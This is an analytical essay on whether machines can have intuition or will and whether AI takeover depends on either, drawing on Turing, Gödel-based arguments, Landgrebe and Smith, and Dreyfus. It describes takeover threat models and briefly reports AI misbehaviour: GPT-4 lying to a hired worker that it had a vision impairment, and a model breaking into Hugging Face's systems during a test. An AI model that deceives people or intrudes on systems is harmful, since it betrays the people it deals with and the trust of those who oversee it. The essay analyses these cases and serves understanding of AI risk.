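# Can machines replicate human intuition and volition, and does the risk of AI takeover depend on it?

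## The claim, its terms and its two routes to the takeover debate

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain control over humanity's future against the will of humans. Many people think this cannot happen. They argue that machines lack intuition, judgment and a will of their own, and that nothing without these could take over a world full of people who have them. Others reply that intuition and will are functions a machine can perform, or that a takeover would not need them. The dispute draws on the philosophy of mind, the psychology of expert judgment and, more recently, records of what AI systems do when they work unsupervised.

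Several opinion pieces made versions of the denial in 2026. In July, Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, wrote in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* that computers have no goals apart from their instructions, and that even a superintelligent one would wait for input. That same week, it emerged that a model from the company OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a library of AI software, during a security test. The National's *No, AI does not have 'free will'* (2026) described the break-in as systems behaving exactly as people had designed them to. In September, the engineer Jacob Coxon left the AI company Anthropic, warning that the people who build AI believe it could kill everyone. A columnist at TechCentral.ie, an Irish technology site, answered that AI "cannot decide anything as it lacks a mind".

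A columnist for the Cyprus Mail (2026) put the question to ChatGPT, which replied "I don't have an independent will" and went on to explain how a system with a powerful objective might harm people without hating them. The reply is poor evidence either way, since a chatbot produces text about itself by the same process as text about anything else. The historian Yuval Noah Harari takes the opposite view. In a speech at Davos in January, reported in The News' *When AI decides* (2026), he called AI "a knife that can decide by itself" whether to cut salad or commit murder.

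Harari and the columnists all lean on the word "decide", and none of them stops to say what a decision takes.

### The argument in premises

Written out, the denial has this form:

- Requirement: an AI system can take over only if it has capacity X.
- Impossibility: no machine can have X.
- Conclusion: no machine can take over.

Anyone who accepts Requirement and Impossibility has to accept the conclusion, as long as X means the same thing in both. Authors differ on what X stands for, and Briggs combines several candidates in *Top 10 Reasons AI Will Never Become Superintelligence*, writing that computer models have no will, no agency and no intellect, "and so will not take over the world". It helps to separate two of these, because they lead to the conclusion by different routes.

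On the ability route, X is intuition or judgment. Taking control from billions of people, many of whom would resist, means reading opponents, acting on partial information and improvising when a plan fails. On this route, a machine without intuition could never do these things well enough to win. Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* comes close to this view. It finds that leading models still fall short in consistent reasoning, long-term planning and work outside their training data, and that their knowledge of the physical world is second-hand because they have no body. But present failings show only that machines can't take over yet, and even that conclusion may not hold as models improve. To show that machines could never take over, the ability route needs a claim about every possible machine. Briggs makes such a claim when he says that no computer made of switches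 can perform induction, by which he means grasping a universal truth from particular cases. Arguments from Gödel's theorem are meant to establish the same kind of limit mathematically.

On the motive route, X is volition. The argument is that a machine, however capable, never tries to take over because it wants nothing. Kaplan takes this route when he writes that AIs "don't 'want' anything at all", as the philosopher John Searle did in a 2014 review of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The usual reply disputes only Requirement. Cashmore (2026), in *AI Can Destroy Humanity. But Why Would It?*, grants that machines have no feelings or drives, but points out that in Darwin's theory a lifeform can survive without any conscious desire to. A system that rewrote its own code to compete for resources might gradually come to preserve itself in the same way. In The Tribune's *Superintelligent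 AI may not be ‘evil’*, the AI architect Juan Diego Raimondi compares people to ants in the path of a new road whose builders have no wish to hurt them.

The ability route depends on machines lacking intuition and the motive route on their lacking a will, so refuting one does not refute the other. A sceptic about takeover therefore needs only one route to succeed, while anyone who fears a takeover has to find a fault in both.

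### What counts as a takeover

AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" means existential risk) lays out the standard argument for worry before criticising it. In that argument, AI systems with bad goals take control of the future from humans, either quickly, through overwhelming technology or strategy, or gradually, by gathering power and resources.

RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview with the researcher Benjamin Boudreaux, describes an attempt to model the slow version. His team started from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. They added AIs to the groups and tracked how many humans and AIs belonged to the "decisive coalitions", the subsets whose agreement settles the outcome. In the model's end state, humans have lost their collective agency and cannot recover it unless the AIs hand power back. Even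 then, people might no longer have the skills to use it. A slow takeover seems to require less of a machine than a sudden seizure does, since no system has to outwit an alert opponent on a single day.

Neither misuse of AI nor a handover of control that people choose and can undo is a takeover. Briggs and Kaplan both grant that people can do great damage with AI, but in those cases people are in charge of the damage. In November 2026 the news site Axios reported a debate over whether people should eventually hand some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, recounts that Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei answered that humans should never "surrender human free will" to AI. A voluntary handover becomes a takeover if people later want control back and cannot get it.

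### Intuition, volition and discretion

Intuition is fast judgment that a person makes without being able to fully state the reasons for it. Entrepreneur's *Why Humans Still Matter in the Age of Intelligent Machines* gives an everyday example, in which a person walks into a room and senses that something is wrong before anyone has spoken. If asked how they know, they can offer only fragments, such as a silence or the way somebody is standing.

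Volition is the capacity to form an intention, choose among options and start or withhold an action. "Will" means the same thing here. For example, someone who writes an angry email intending to send it, then decides to delete it instead, has formed an intention, chosen between options and withheld an action.

Discretion is judgment used where rules do not settle what to do, including judgment about when to set a rule aside. For example, a driver waiting at a red light edges over the stop line to let an ambulance with its siren on pass. Discretion draws on both intuition and volition, because she has to see quickly that the rule fits the situation badly and then act on what she sees.

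### Replication in performance and in kind

A machine replicates a capacity in performance if it produces the same results, by whatever process. It replicates the capacity in kind if it has the capacity itself, along with whatever experience, meaning or life that capacity requires. The writer in Entrepreneur means replication in kind when saying there are things that AI cannot replicate "in the way a human being experiences them". Eisenstein draws the same distinction in *The Lost Subject* when he questions the assumption that a computer could have consciousness "actually instantiated" in it rather than merely simulated.

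For some things, the difference between simulating and replicating is clear. A computer model of a storm produces no rain, while a computer model of an adding machine really does add. Much of the dispute over whether machines differ from humans in kind is about whether intuition and will are more like storms or more like addition.

Good results alone do not settle whether a machine has replicated human intuition or volition. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores an astronomically large table of every sensible conversation of a given length and answers each remark by looking up the next line. It would talk as well as a person, but Block argued that it would have no intelligence, and that what happens inside a system therefore matters to whether it is intelligent.

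Functionalism is the view that a mental capacity is defined by what it does, not what it is made of. Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor developed the view, identifying a mental state by its relations to inputs, outputs and other mental states. On this view, a silicon machine with the right organisation really has the capacity. Functionalists need not accept that matching outputs are enough. They can agree with Block about his table, which has no inner states that interact in the right way, and still expect some other machine to have the capacity. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, applies a similar test to the will, asking whether there are good explanatory reasons to view a system as an intentional agent.

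The two premises are most plausible under different senses of X. Impossibility is most plausible when X means the capacity in kind, because nobody knows how to show that a machine feels uneasy on entering a room. Requirement is most plausible when X means performance, because people defending a power grid against an AI system have to cope with what the system does, whether or not it has a feel for the work. A speaker who switches between the two senses, often without noticing, reaches a conclusion that neither sense supports.

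A sceptic can repair the argument in two ways. The first is to use the performance sense throughout, which makes Impossibility a forecast that test results may overturn. The second is to use the kind sense throughout and explain why a takeover would require genuine intuition or volition. The most promising explanation is that the two senses are connected, because a machine without lived experience, or one that doesn't actually care how things turn out, will never match human results in the hardest cases. This is a serious position, and it means that evidence about performance can test the claim about kind.

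### How an AI agent is made and run

An AI agent is an AI system that takes many steps towards a task without a human choosing each one. Today it is usually a language model with tools. *The Battle for Autonomy in the Age of Illusions* lists typical work for agents: connecting to services, managing information, navigating interfaces and performing tasks for users. This work relies on four processes.

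Engineers first train a neural network to predict text. The network is a large system of arithmetic operations whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Engineers feed it an enormous body of text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A training program then computes a penalty, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually follows. A probability of 0.25 gives a penalty of about 1.39, and a probability of 0.9 gives only about 0.11. The program shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats the process across the whole body of text.

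The next stage is reinforcement learning, or training by reward. The model produces whole attempts at a task, such as repairing faulty software, and a scorer grades each one. The scorer may be a person, a second model trained on people's preferences, or an automatic check such as whether the repaired software passes its tests. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to make the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. It reinforces a method that the designers never thought of, or would have disliked, as much as the intended one if the scorer rates both equally highly.

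The finished model still outputs only probabilities for the next token. A sampling program picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next one. The same request can therefore produce different answers.

The model becomes an agent when it is run in a loop. An ordinary program, called a harness, puts the task and a description of the available tools into the model's input. When the output contains a request in the right format, such as to search the web or run a command, the harness carries it out, appends the result to the text and runs the model again. The loop continues until the output signals that the task is finished or the harness reaches a limit on time or money.

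| Process | What humans specify | What no human specifies |
|---|---|---|
| Text prediction | The network's design, the training text, the penalty | The values of the parameters and the patterns they come to hold |
| Reinforcement learning | The tasks and the scoring rule | The methods that earn a high score |
| Sampling | The procedure and how much chance it allows | The token that comes out on a given draw |
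| Loop with tools | The task, the tools, the permissions, the limits | The steps between the task and the result |

An old test of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, illustrates the division. Harari has told audiences that the model could not solve a visual puzzle meant to keep robots off a website, so it hired a human to do it and lied to him about being a robot. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), which Nautilus also ran, reports from the transcripts that the researchers had told the model to hire somebody. They gave it an account on a site for odd jobs, a false name and a credit card, and prompted it when it lost the thread. The plan was therefore theirs, but the model produced the lie itself, claiming a vision impairment when the worker asked whether he was dealing with a robot. The essay explains the claim as a statistically likely thing for someone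 in that position to say. That seems right as an account of the mechanism, but the lie still worked.

The National's phrase "as designed" fits the middle column of the table but not the right-hand one, where there is no design to conform to. Kaplan calls behaviour that departs from what people intended a bug. That may be the right word, but it assigns fault without indicating how often such behaviour will occur or how much harm it could do. Kaplan is also right that a model does nothing until it receives input, but in a loop one input can set off hundreds of steps.

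### Turing's list of objections

Most of this quarrel is older than the machines. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed to replace the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator, exchanging typed messages, tries to tell a computer from a person. His friend Robin Gandy said that the paper was meant less as a contribution to philosophy than as "propaganda" for taking computers seriously. The game is a test of performance, and Turing knew that many readers would refuse it. He answered nine objections:

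- theological: thinking belongs to an immortal soul
- "heads in the sand": the consequences of thinking machines would be too dreadful
- mathematical: logic sets limits to what any such machine can answer
- consciousness: a machine would not feel anything
- various disabilities: no machine will ever do X
- Lady Lovelace's: a machine originates nothing
- continuity: the nervous system does not work in discrete steps
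- informality of behaviour: no set of rules covers human conduct
- extrasensory perception: telepathy would give humans an edge (Turing thought the evidence for it overwhelming)

Ada Lovelace wrote in 1842 that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer, had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing replied that machines frequently surprised him, and that the teacher of a learning machine would often know little about what was going on inside it. Kaplan's view that computers have no goals beyond their instructions descends from Lovelace's, and the right-hand column of the table is roughly Turing's answer to it.

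According to the argument from informality, no rulebook can cover every situation, such as a faulty traffic light showing red and green together, so people do not live by rules and are therefore not machines. Turing agreed about the rulebook, but he distinguished rules of conduct, which a person can consult and follow, from laws of behaviour, which govern a body whether or not anyone can state them. For example, no programmer wrote a language model a rule for a faulty light, but arithmetic fixes the probability of every token the model might produce in writing about it.

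In the same paper, Turing described training a machine with reward and punishment signals, defined so that they "do not presuppose any feelings", and advised building in a random element. Both ideas are now standard practice. He also listed things that machines supposedly could not do, including having initiative, telling right from wrong and doing something really new. He attributed most of these claims to people's experience with the simple machines they had seen so far.

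The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson raised the objection from consciousness. He wanted a machine to write a sonnet because of emotions it felt, and not "merely artificially signal" them, which is a demand for replication in kind. Turing thought that this demand, taken to its extreme, would leave each of us certain of no mind but our own. He also noticed that many of the other objections turned into this one when challenged. A critic who is told how a machine might do what he had ruled out is seldom impressed, because the method is mechanical and therefore seems "rather base" to him.

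## Mathematical arguments that human insight cannot be computed

The mathematical objection on Turing's list holds that logic prevents every computer from answering some questions that people can answer. It does not depend on what a machine feels. If it is true, better hardware and more training will not help, and the ability route has the claim it needs about every possible machine. Later versions start from Gödel's theorem, the physics of complex systems or the theory of how long computations take.

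### Turing on intuition and ingenuity

Turing had worked on the problem twelve years before he listed the objection, in his doctoral thesis, *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1938, published 1939). It divides mathematical reasoning between two faculties, intuition and ingenuity. Intuition makes "spontaneous judgments which are not the result of conscious trains of reasoning". Ingenuity arranges statements, and perhaps diagrams, so that each intuitive step is hard to doubt. For example, someone may simply see that every whole number above 1 breaks down into primes in only one way, as 12 breaks down into 2 × 2 × 3. A detailed proof confirms this using smaller intuitive judgments that are harder to dispute.

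A formal system reduces the need for intuition further. It consists of fixed axioms and rules for deriving statements from them, so a machine could check every step. In 1931, Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic leaves some arithmetical truths unproved. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. Gödel's result ended some mathematicians' hope that a single set of rules would make intuition unnecessary.

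Turing asked how much intuition mathematicians would still need. In theory, he could do without ingenuity, because a machine can list every proof in a system until it reaches the wanted theorem. To reduce the need for intuition, he built a sequence of systems. Take a system L and add an axiom that L cannot prove, such as the statement that L is consistent. The result, L₁, proves more than L does. Repeating the step gives L₂, L₃ and so on. After infinitely many steps, one can combine all these systems into a new one and continue from there. The ordinals in Turing's title are the numbers that label the systems, including those that come after the first infinitely many.

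Turing proved that one such ladder reaches every truth of a certain simple form, but remarked that the result was "of no value". The ladder only moves the need for intuition from the proof to the choice of label, because somebody has to recognise that a formula really does label a rung, and no mechanical test can do this for every formula. With Fermat's last theorem, for example, choosing the right formula would already amount to assuming the theorem.

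Turing called the judgments of intuition "by no means invariably correct", which matters for the arguments others later built on his work. He did not suggest what happens in the brain when someone makes such a judgment. The biographical article *Alan Turing* points out that the word "brain" does not appear in his writing from those years.

### The argument of Lucas and Penrose

The philosopher J. R. Lucas went further. In *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), he argued that Gödel's theorem proves that minds are not machines. The physicist Roger Penrose defended versions of the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). It runs as follows:

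1. Suppose that some machine produces exactly the arithmetical statements that a certain mathematician could prove. The machine follows fixed rules, so its output is the set of theorems of a formal system, F.
2. Gödel showed how to construct, from the rules of F, an arithmetical sentence G that is true if and only if F does not prove G.
3. If F is consistent, it does not prove G. Suppose that it did. F can check its own proofs, so it would also prove the statement "F proves G". But G amounts to the statement "F does not prove G", so F would have contradicted itself.
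4. G is therefore true, because F does not prove it.
5. The mathematician can follow this reasoning, and so she sees that G is true.
6. She can prove something that F cannot, so she is not F. The same reasoning works for any machine, so she is not a machine.

Adding G to F as a new axiom does not help, because the enlarged system has its own Gödel sentence, which the mathematician can also see is true.

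Penrose argued that if people can see truths that no computation reaches, then, as *Alan Turing* summarises his view, there must be uncomputable physical operations in the brain. Known physical laws appear to be computable, so Penrose thought that physics would need a new theory. He also held that no computer could fully imitate even the outward effects of understanding, and he distinguished this claim from the view that a computer could imitate them without understanding anything.

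### What the mathematician has to know

Critics have mostly attacked the fifth step, in which the mathematician sees that G is true. Hilary Putnam had already made the main objection in *Minds and Machines* (1960), in answer to an earlier version of the argument. The mathematician can prove only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, she has to know that F is consistent. Gödel's second theorem shows that F cannot prove its own consistency, so she would outdo the machine if she could prove it. But F is supposed to generate all of her mathematics. It might have an enormous number of rules, and she would have to vouch for every one of them.

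Mathematicians have been wrong before about whether a system is consistent. Gottlob Frege spent years building a logical foundation for arithmetic. In 1902, when the second volume of this work was in press, Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that his system contained a contradiction, which Frege had not noticed.

Lucas answered that an inconsistent system proves every statement, including 2 + 2 = 5, while people do not assert everything. This is true of a system that draws every consequence of its axioms. But a person can hold two conflicting beliefs for years without noticing, and a computer program can likewise contain conflicting data if it doesn't work out everything the data imply. Turing argued similarly in 1950 that although the theorems show that a machine that never errs must leave some questions unanswered, people often give wrong answers themselves.

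In 1994 Penrose offered a second argument, designed to avoid the problem. Suppose I am F. I trust my own mathematical reasoning, so F must be sound, that is, it proves only truths. The system F′, which is F plus the statement "I am F", must then be sound too, so its Gödel sentence is true. But I derived this from the supposition that I am F, and F′ contains exactly what follows from that supposition. F′ should therefore be able to prove its own Gödel sentence, which is impossible, so I am not F.

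The logician Solomon Feferman, in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (1995), found technical errors in the logic of Penrose's book and doubted that correcting them would save its conclusion. He agreed with Penrose that understanding is essential to how mathematicians find proofs, but denied that Gödel's theorem establishes this.

Peter Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized*, wrote out the assumptions about knowledge, truth and proof as axioms and found no way to derive from them that the mind is not a machine. The trouble with Penrose's second argument is the phrase "I trust my own reasoning". A reasoner who applies that trust without restriction to statements about her own reasoning runs into paradoxes like the liar's "I am lying", whether or not she is a machine. The contradiction Penrose found is therefore no evidence that the reasoner isn't F.

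### Gödel's own conclusion

Gödel himself made a weaker claim. In a 1951 lecture to American mathematicians, he argued that either the human mind surpasses every machine in mathematics, or there are arithmetical problems that no human mind could ever solve, or both.

Suppose that a machine F proves exactly the statements that people could ever prove, and that all of these statements are true. Then F is consistent, so its Gödel sentence G is true and F does not prove it. People cannot prove G either, since they prove only what F does, and they cannot refute it, since it is true. G is therefore a problem that no human could ever solve.

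Gödel believed that the mind surpasses machines, but he knew he had not proved it. Koellner's axioms imply the either-or statement but don't settle which side is true. "People" in that statement means idealised people, who have unlimited time and paper and never make mistakes. Even if such people surpass every machine, it doesn't follow that any living mathematician does, and by 2026 AI systems were producing original proofs.

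### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, reach a stronger conclusion without relying on Gödel sentences. Jobst Landgrebe runs an AI company and Barry Smith is a philosopher. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that equals or exceeds human intelligence, or that copes at least as well as people do with the problems of the world around them. Their argument, slightly simplified, is this:

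- To build an AGI, engineers would need technology with intelligence at least comparable to a human being's.
- The only way to get it is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
- To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
- Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
- The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
- AGI is therefore impossible.

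By "impossible" they mean that mathematics rules out AGI in advance, not that today's technology falls short or that AGI would break a law of physics. They compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. They make the same claim about animal intelligence, holding that no one will ever engineer a machine with the general intelligence of a crow.

They also connect the argument to takeover. An AI that set out to build ever more intelligent successors would at first need human help. It would have to persuade people to assist it through a series of complicated goals, and only an AGI could do that. (They deny separately that a machine could have a will.)

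Everything turns on what counts as complex. Landgrebe and Smith give seven marks of a complex system, any one of which is enough:

- It evolves, so that new kinds of parts and behaviour appear over time.
- How its parts interact depends on which parts they are.
- Several physical forces act on it at once, in combinations that nobody can untangle.
- It is non-ergodic, meaning that averages over many cases or long periods do not capture what it does.
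- It is driven, taking in energy from outside and never settling into balance.
- Its behaviour depends on its surroundings.
- It is chaotic, so that tiny differences at the start grow into large ones.

A betting game shows what non-ergodic means. A gambler stakes everything on each toss of a coin, gaining 50 per cent on heads and losing 40 per cent on tails. Averaged over many gamblers, money grows by 5 per cent a toss. But a single gambler who keeps playing almost certainly loses nearly everything, because one head and one tail turn 100 dollars into 90. The average is therefore a poor guide to whether a person should play.

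Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with "logic systems", which have none of the seven marks. Engineers can predict how logic systems behave, and every computer program is one. A nuclear reactor is a logic system while it runs normally but becomes a complex system when it goes out of control. Simon (2023), reviewing the book, says the whole case depends on the claim that AI systems cannot adequately model complex systems.

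Erik Larson argued in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that human-level AI would need abduction, the forming of a plausible guess to explain what one sees, and that nobody was working on it. Landgrebe and Smith describe abduction as a mixture of intuition and guessing, and suspect that researchers avoid it because every attempt to engineer it has failed. Rapaport (2024) replies in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* that researchers have published on abductive logic for decades. He takes the oversight as a sign that Landgrebe and Smith's survey of possible methods is incomplete.

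### Whether ChatGPT changed anything

The first edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* appeared in August 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, as Hastings notes in *In Our Own Image* (2024). Landgrebe and Smith maintain that ChatGPT changed nothing. Their second edition (2025) keeps the core argument and, according to the publisher's summary, extends it to large language models.

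They argue that ChatGPT is still narrow AI, though its range is very wide, because it can respond only to prompts that its training material covers. Their standard of intelligence comes from the philosopher Max Scheler, who held that an animal acts intelligently when it responds to a new situation suitably and immediately, without trial and error. They also argue that no training set could contain a representative sample of possible conversations. Each remark allows many replies, so after a few exchanges the possible conversations outnumber the stars in the galaxy.

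But a system doesn't have to be trained on every case if the cases share a pattern. There are 10⁴⁰ ways to pair two whole numbers of up to 20 digits, yet a child who has practised a few hundred sums can add any pair of them. Whether conversation has patterns that a network can learn is an empirical question. An anonymous reviewer in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) judged that language models had already mastered grammar and were well on the way to mastering meaning. The reviewer left open whether the models would master the use of language in context, which is where Landgrebe and Smith expect them to fail.

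### Matching the results without modelling the brain

An engineer may not need a model of the brain. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." Rapaport distinguishes two aims that are both called "modelling". A machine simulates a person's behaviour if it produces the same outputs from the same inputs by any method, and emulates it if it also goes through the same steps. Rapaport argues that most AI researchers want only to simulate behaviour, so a proof that emulation is impossible would not stop them.

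Human intelligence covers a range, and an AGI would only have to fall somewhere within it, not match any particular brain. This greatly weakens the argument from chaos. Chaos prevents forecasters from saying whether it will rain in a given town three months from now, but their models still produce realistic weather. Similarly, a machine could bargain as well as a competent person even if no one could predict what such a person would say next.

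Rapaport also doubts that Landgrebe and Smith have shown a mathematical impossibility. Their own example of one is the halting problem. Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. He did this by assuming that such a program exists and deriving a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith offer no proof of that type. They survey existing kinds of models and find that each fails, often adding a qualifier such as "any existing form of mathematics". To show that no future method could succeed, they cite the pessimism of physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport points out that nobody could have imagined calculus before Newton and Leibniz.

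Landgrebe and Smith have answered that they never asked for a perfect model. They say that nobody can model even a parrot foraging in an unfamiliar place, even approximately, and that engineers cannot build something to meet a requirement without a model of what would meet it. This describes bridge-building well but the training of neural networks poorly, because engineers training a network specify a score and an automatic procedure finds the parameters. They can then test whether the system does the job without a theory of how it does it.

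This is the weakest part of the argument. As the review in Astral Codex Ten points out, people often build things they do not understand, so we may be able to build intelligent systems even if they are too complex to predict. But it would then be very hard to guarantee that they are safe, and the argument would give readers a reason for fear, contrary to the book's subtitle, *Artificial Intelligence without Fear*.

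### Accepting the argument and rejecting the title

Fjelland (2024), in *Computers will not acquire general intelligence*, accepts Landgrebe and Smith's argument that AGI is impossible but not the claim in their title. He doubts that ruling the world requires general intelligence, and gives the politicians of the past decade as a reason for doubt. In the terms of the earlier argument, he accepts Impossibility and disputes Requirement.

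He is concerned that people who rely on machines lose the skills they stop practising, not that machines will literally rule, as the robots do in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* In 1995 the passenger ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston, steering by satellite navigation. About an hour out, an antenna fault made the position readings wrong. The ship drifted off course for some thirty hours, and the officer on watch trusted the equipment so much that he did not report failing to see an important buoy. The ship ran onto a sandbar.

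The *Royal Majesty* incident illustrates the loss of skills that could make a slow takeover like the one RAND modelled hard to undo. Machines far less capable than an AGI could cause that loss. The incident was not yet a takeover, because nothing on the ship sought control and the crew could have taken over the steering at any moment had they realised they needed to.

### Learning human behaviour in a reasonable time

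In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) allow that human thinking may be a kind of computation. They argue, however, that engineers cannot obtain a human-like machine by training it on data, the method that Landgrebe and Smith's critics rely on, because the search for the right program would take too long.

In one argument, a hypothetical engineer works in ideal conditions. She can draw as many error-free examples as she likes of what people do in various situations, and she can use any learning method. She has to find a program, below a certain length, that behaves as people do, but it only has to match their behavior slightly better than chance.

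The theorem concerns how the number of steps needed grows as situations become more complicated. Let n be the amount of information needed to describe a situation. If the number of steps grows as n³, doubling n multiplies the steps by eight, which faster computers can handle. If it grows as 2ⁿ, adding one to n doubles the steps, and at n = 300 there are more steps than atoms in the observable universe. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

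Van Rooij and colleagues prove that their engineer's problem is intractable by showing that a fast method for it would also give a fast method for another learning problem, which earlier work had shown to be hard. That in turn would give fast methods for a huge class of puzzles whose solutions are easy to check but seem hard to find. The theorem assumes that no such methods exist, which nearly all computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

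The proof also makes an assumption about the data. Michael Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, objects that it lets the examples follow any statistical pattern, including patterns contrived to be as hard to learn as possible. Human behaviour follows a particular pattern, and people's habits, grammar and shared purposes give it a great deal of structure. The proof shows that no fast method can learn every pattern, which leaves open whether one could learn the human pattern. Similarly, no known method quickly finds the shortest round trip through every possible set of cities, yet delivery companies plan good routes every day.

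Guerzhoy sees two obstacles to repairing the proof. The first is defining "human-like" precisely enough to reason about it mathematically. The second is accounting for the learning system's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to find some patterns more easily than others. A bias that suits human language could make an otherwise hopeless search manageable.

The gap is harder to ignore because the theorem sets a low standard and language models already predict human text far better than chance. A single success cannot refute a claim about how the required computation grows, but this one suggests that human language is not among the hardest cases.

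### Limits on results and limits on method

If Penrose is right, there is a limit on what machines can do. But the failure guaranteed by Gödel's theorem is a failure to prove a sentence built from the machine's own rules, and an AI system attacking a power grid would never need to prove one. The limit would matter for takeover only if the same uncomputable understanding also guides everyday judgment, as Penrose believed. In that case, machines should do worse than people at any task that requires understanding, which tests can check.

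If Landgrebe and Smith are right that nobody can model the brain, machines cannot reach human-level performance by copying the brain in software. This would rule out human-level performance altogether only if there were no other way to reach it, which Landgrebe and Smith have not shown.

If its gap were repaired, the intractability theorem would also limit how machines can be built, by ruling out training as a practical way to produce human-like behaviour. It would not rule out programs that engineers design by hand, or machines that are not human-like at all. A machine could be a better hacker or strategist than any person while using methods no person would use.

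## Arguments from skill, judgment and discretion

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus based his case against AI on how people do things well, such as driving or playing chess. He concluded that they are not following rules, even unconsciously. He first made the case in a 1965 RAND report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, and developed it in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Most AI programs of that period applied explicit rules to symbols that stood for things in the world. This approach could reproduce a skill if the skill consisted of rules that programmers could find and write down. Dreyfus thought there were no such rules, because an expert sees what matters by having a body, needs and a situation to deal with.

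### How a driver stops needing rules

Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, described how adults acquire skills in *Mind over Machine* (1986). Stuart Dreyfus (2004), in *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition*, restates the theory, with driving as one of his examples:

- A novice follows rules that take no experience to apply, such as changing to second gear when the speedometer reaches 10. On a hill, or with a heavy load, the car stalls.
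- An advanced beginner also goes by things he has learned to recognise, such as the sound of a straining engine. Examples teach him that sound, because no list of features captures it.
- A competent driver notices more than he can handle, so he picks a goal and ignores whatever doesn't bear on it. On a curved exit from a motorway he attends to his speed, works out that he is going too fast and decides what to do with the pedals. No rule told him which goal to pick, so he feels responsible for the choice, and a skid shakes him.
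- A proficient driver on a wet bend feels at once that he is going too fast, but still has to decide whether to brake or just ease off.
- An expert doesn't compare options. His foot comes off the accelerator and presses the brake by the right amount.

*Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition* (2021) adds a sixth stage, mastery, for highly motivated people. It keeps the Dreyfus brothers' best-known claim that, when things go normally, experts "don't solve problems and don't make decisions".

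The brothers tested the claim on Julio Kaplan, an international chess master. He played at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard at about one a second, and still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. Conscious calculation can't explain this. But he was only one player in a short series of games, and the games don't show what his brain was doing instead. The psychologist Herbert Simon thought that experts recognise patterns in a way a computer could copy.

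Emotion matters in the theory too. A driver improves because a skid frightens him and a clean corner pleases him, and Patricia Benner's research on student nurses found that those who stayed detached stopped improving. Dreyfus quotes the philosopher John Haugeland's remark that chess programs are good at reaching their goal but "do not give a damn" about winning. If this is right, a machine that cares about nothing will never get past competence, which would give a sceptic the needed link between what kind of thing a machine is and how well it performs. However, emotion's role in the theory is to strengthen approaches that worked and weaken those that didn't, and the scorer in reinforcement learning does this without feeling anything. The brothers would have to show that the feeling contributes something more.

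### Which facts matter

A competent driver ignores most of what he could notice, which raises the question of how he knows what to ignore. AI researchers faced a version of this question in 1969, when John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem. A program that reasons about actions needs information about what each action leaves unchanged. With 100 possible actions and 1,000 properties of the world, it could need up to 100,000 statements, nearly all of them trivial, such as "painting the door does not move it". Logicians later found compact ways to say that things stay as they are unless something changes them.

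Philosophers took up the broader problem of how a system knows which of countless facts bear on the case at hand. Daniel Dennett illustrated it in 1984 with a robot whose spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls out the wagon that carries the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers build a second robot that works out the side effects of its actions. When the bomb goes off, this robot is still proving that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. They teach a third robot to tell relevant effects from irrelevant ones, and it sits outside the room, busy ignoring thousands of effects it has found to be irrelevant.

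Dreyfus believed that people avoid this problem because they never start from neutral facts. He took the idea from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. A carpenter at work reaches for the hammer without first perceiving an object of a certain weight and inferring that it would drive in nails. Similarly, a child near the kerb stands out to a driver at once, because the driver is trying to get somewhere, knows the car takes time to stop and dreads hitting anyone.

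As a forecast about rule-based AI, this argument was right when most experts were wrong. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), Dreyfus and Dreyfus recall that Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, had expected the problem of AI to be more or less solved within a generation. He thought common sense might amount to a few hundred thousand facts. Within about five years he was calling AI one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on. Doug Lenat's Cyc project, which began in 1984, recorded millions of facts and rules by hand without producing the general common sense Lenat hoped for.

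### What learning from examples changed

Neural networks can work without anyone writing down the rules. As early as 1988, the Dreyfus brothers conceded that this approach avoided symbolic AI's mistake of assuming that there must be a theory of every domain. But they thought neural networks might simply be getting "a deserved chance to fail".

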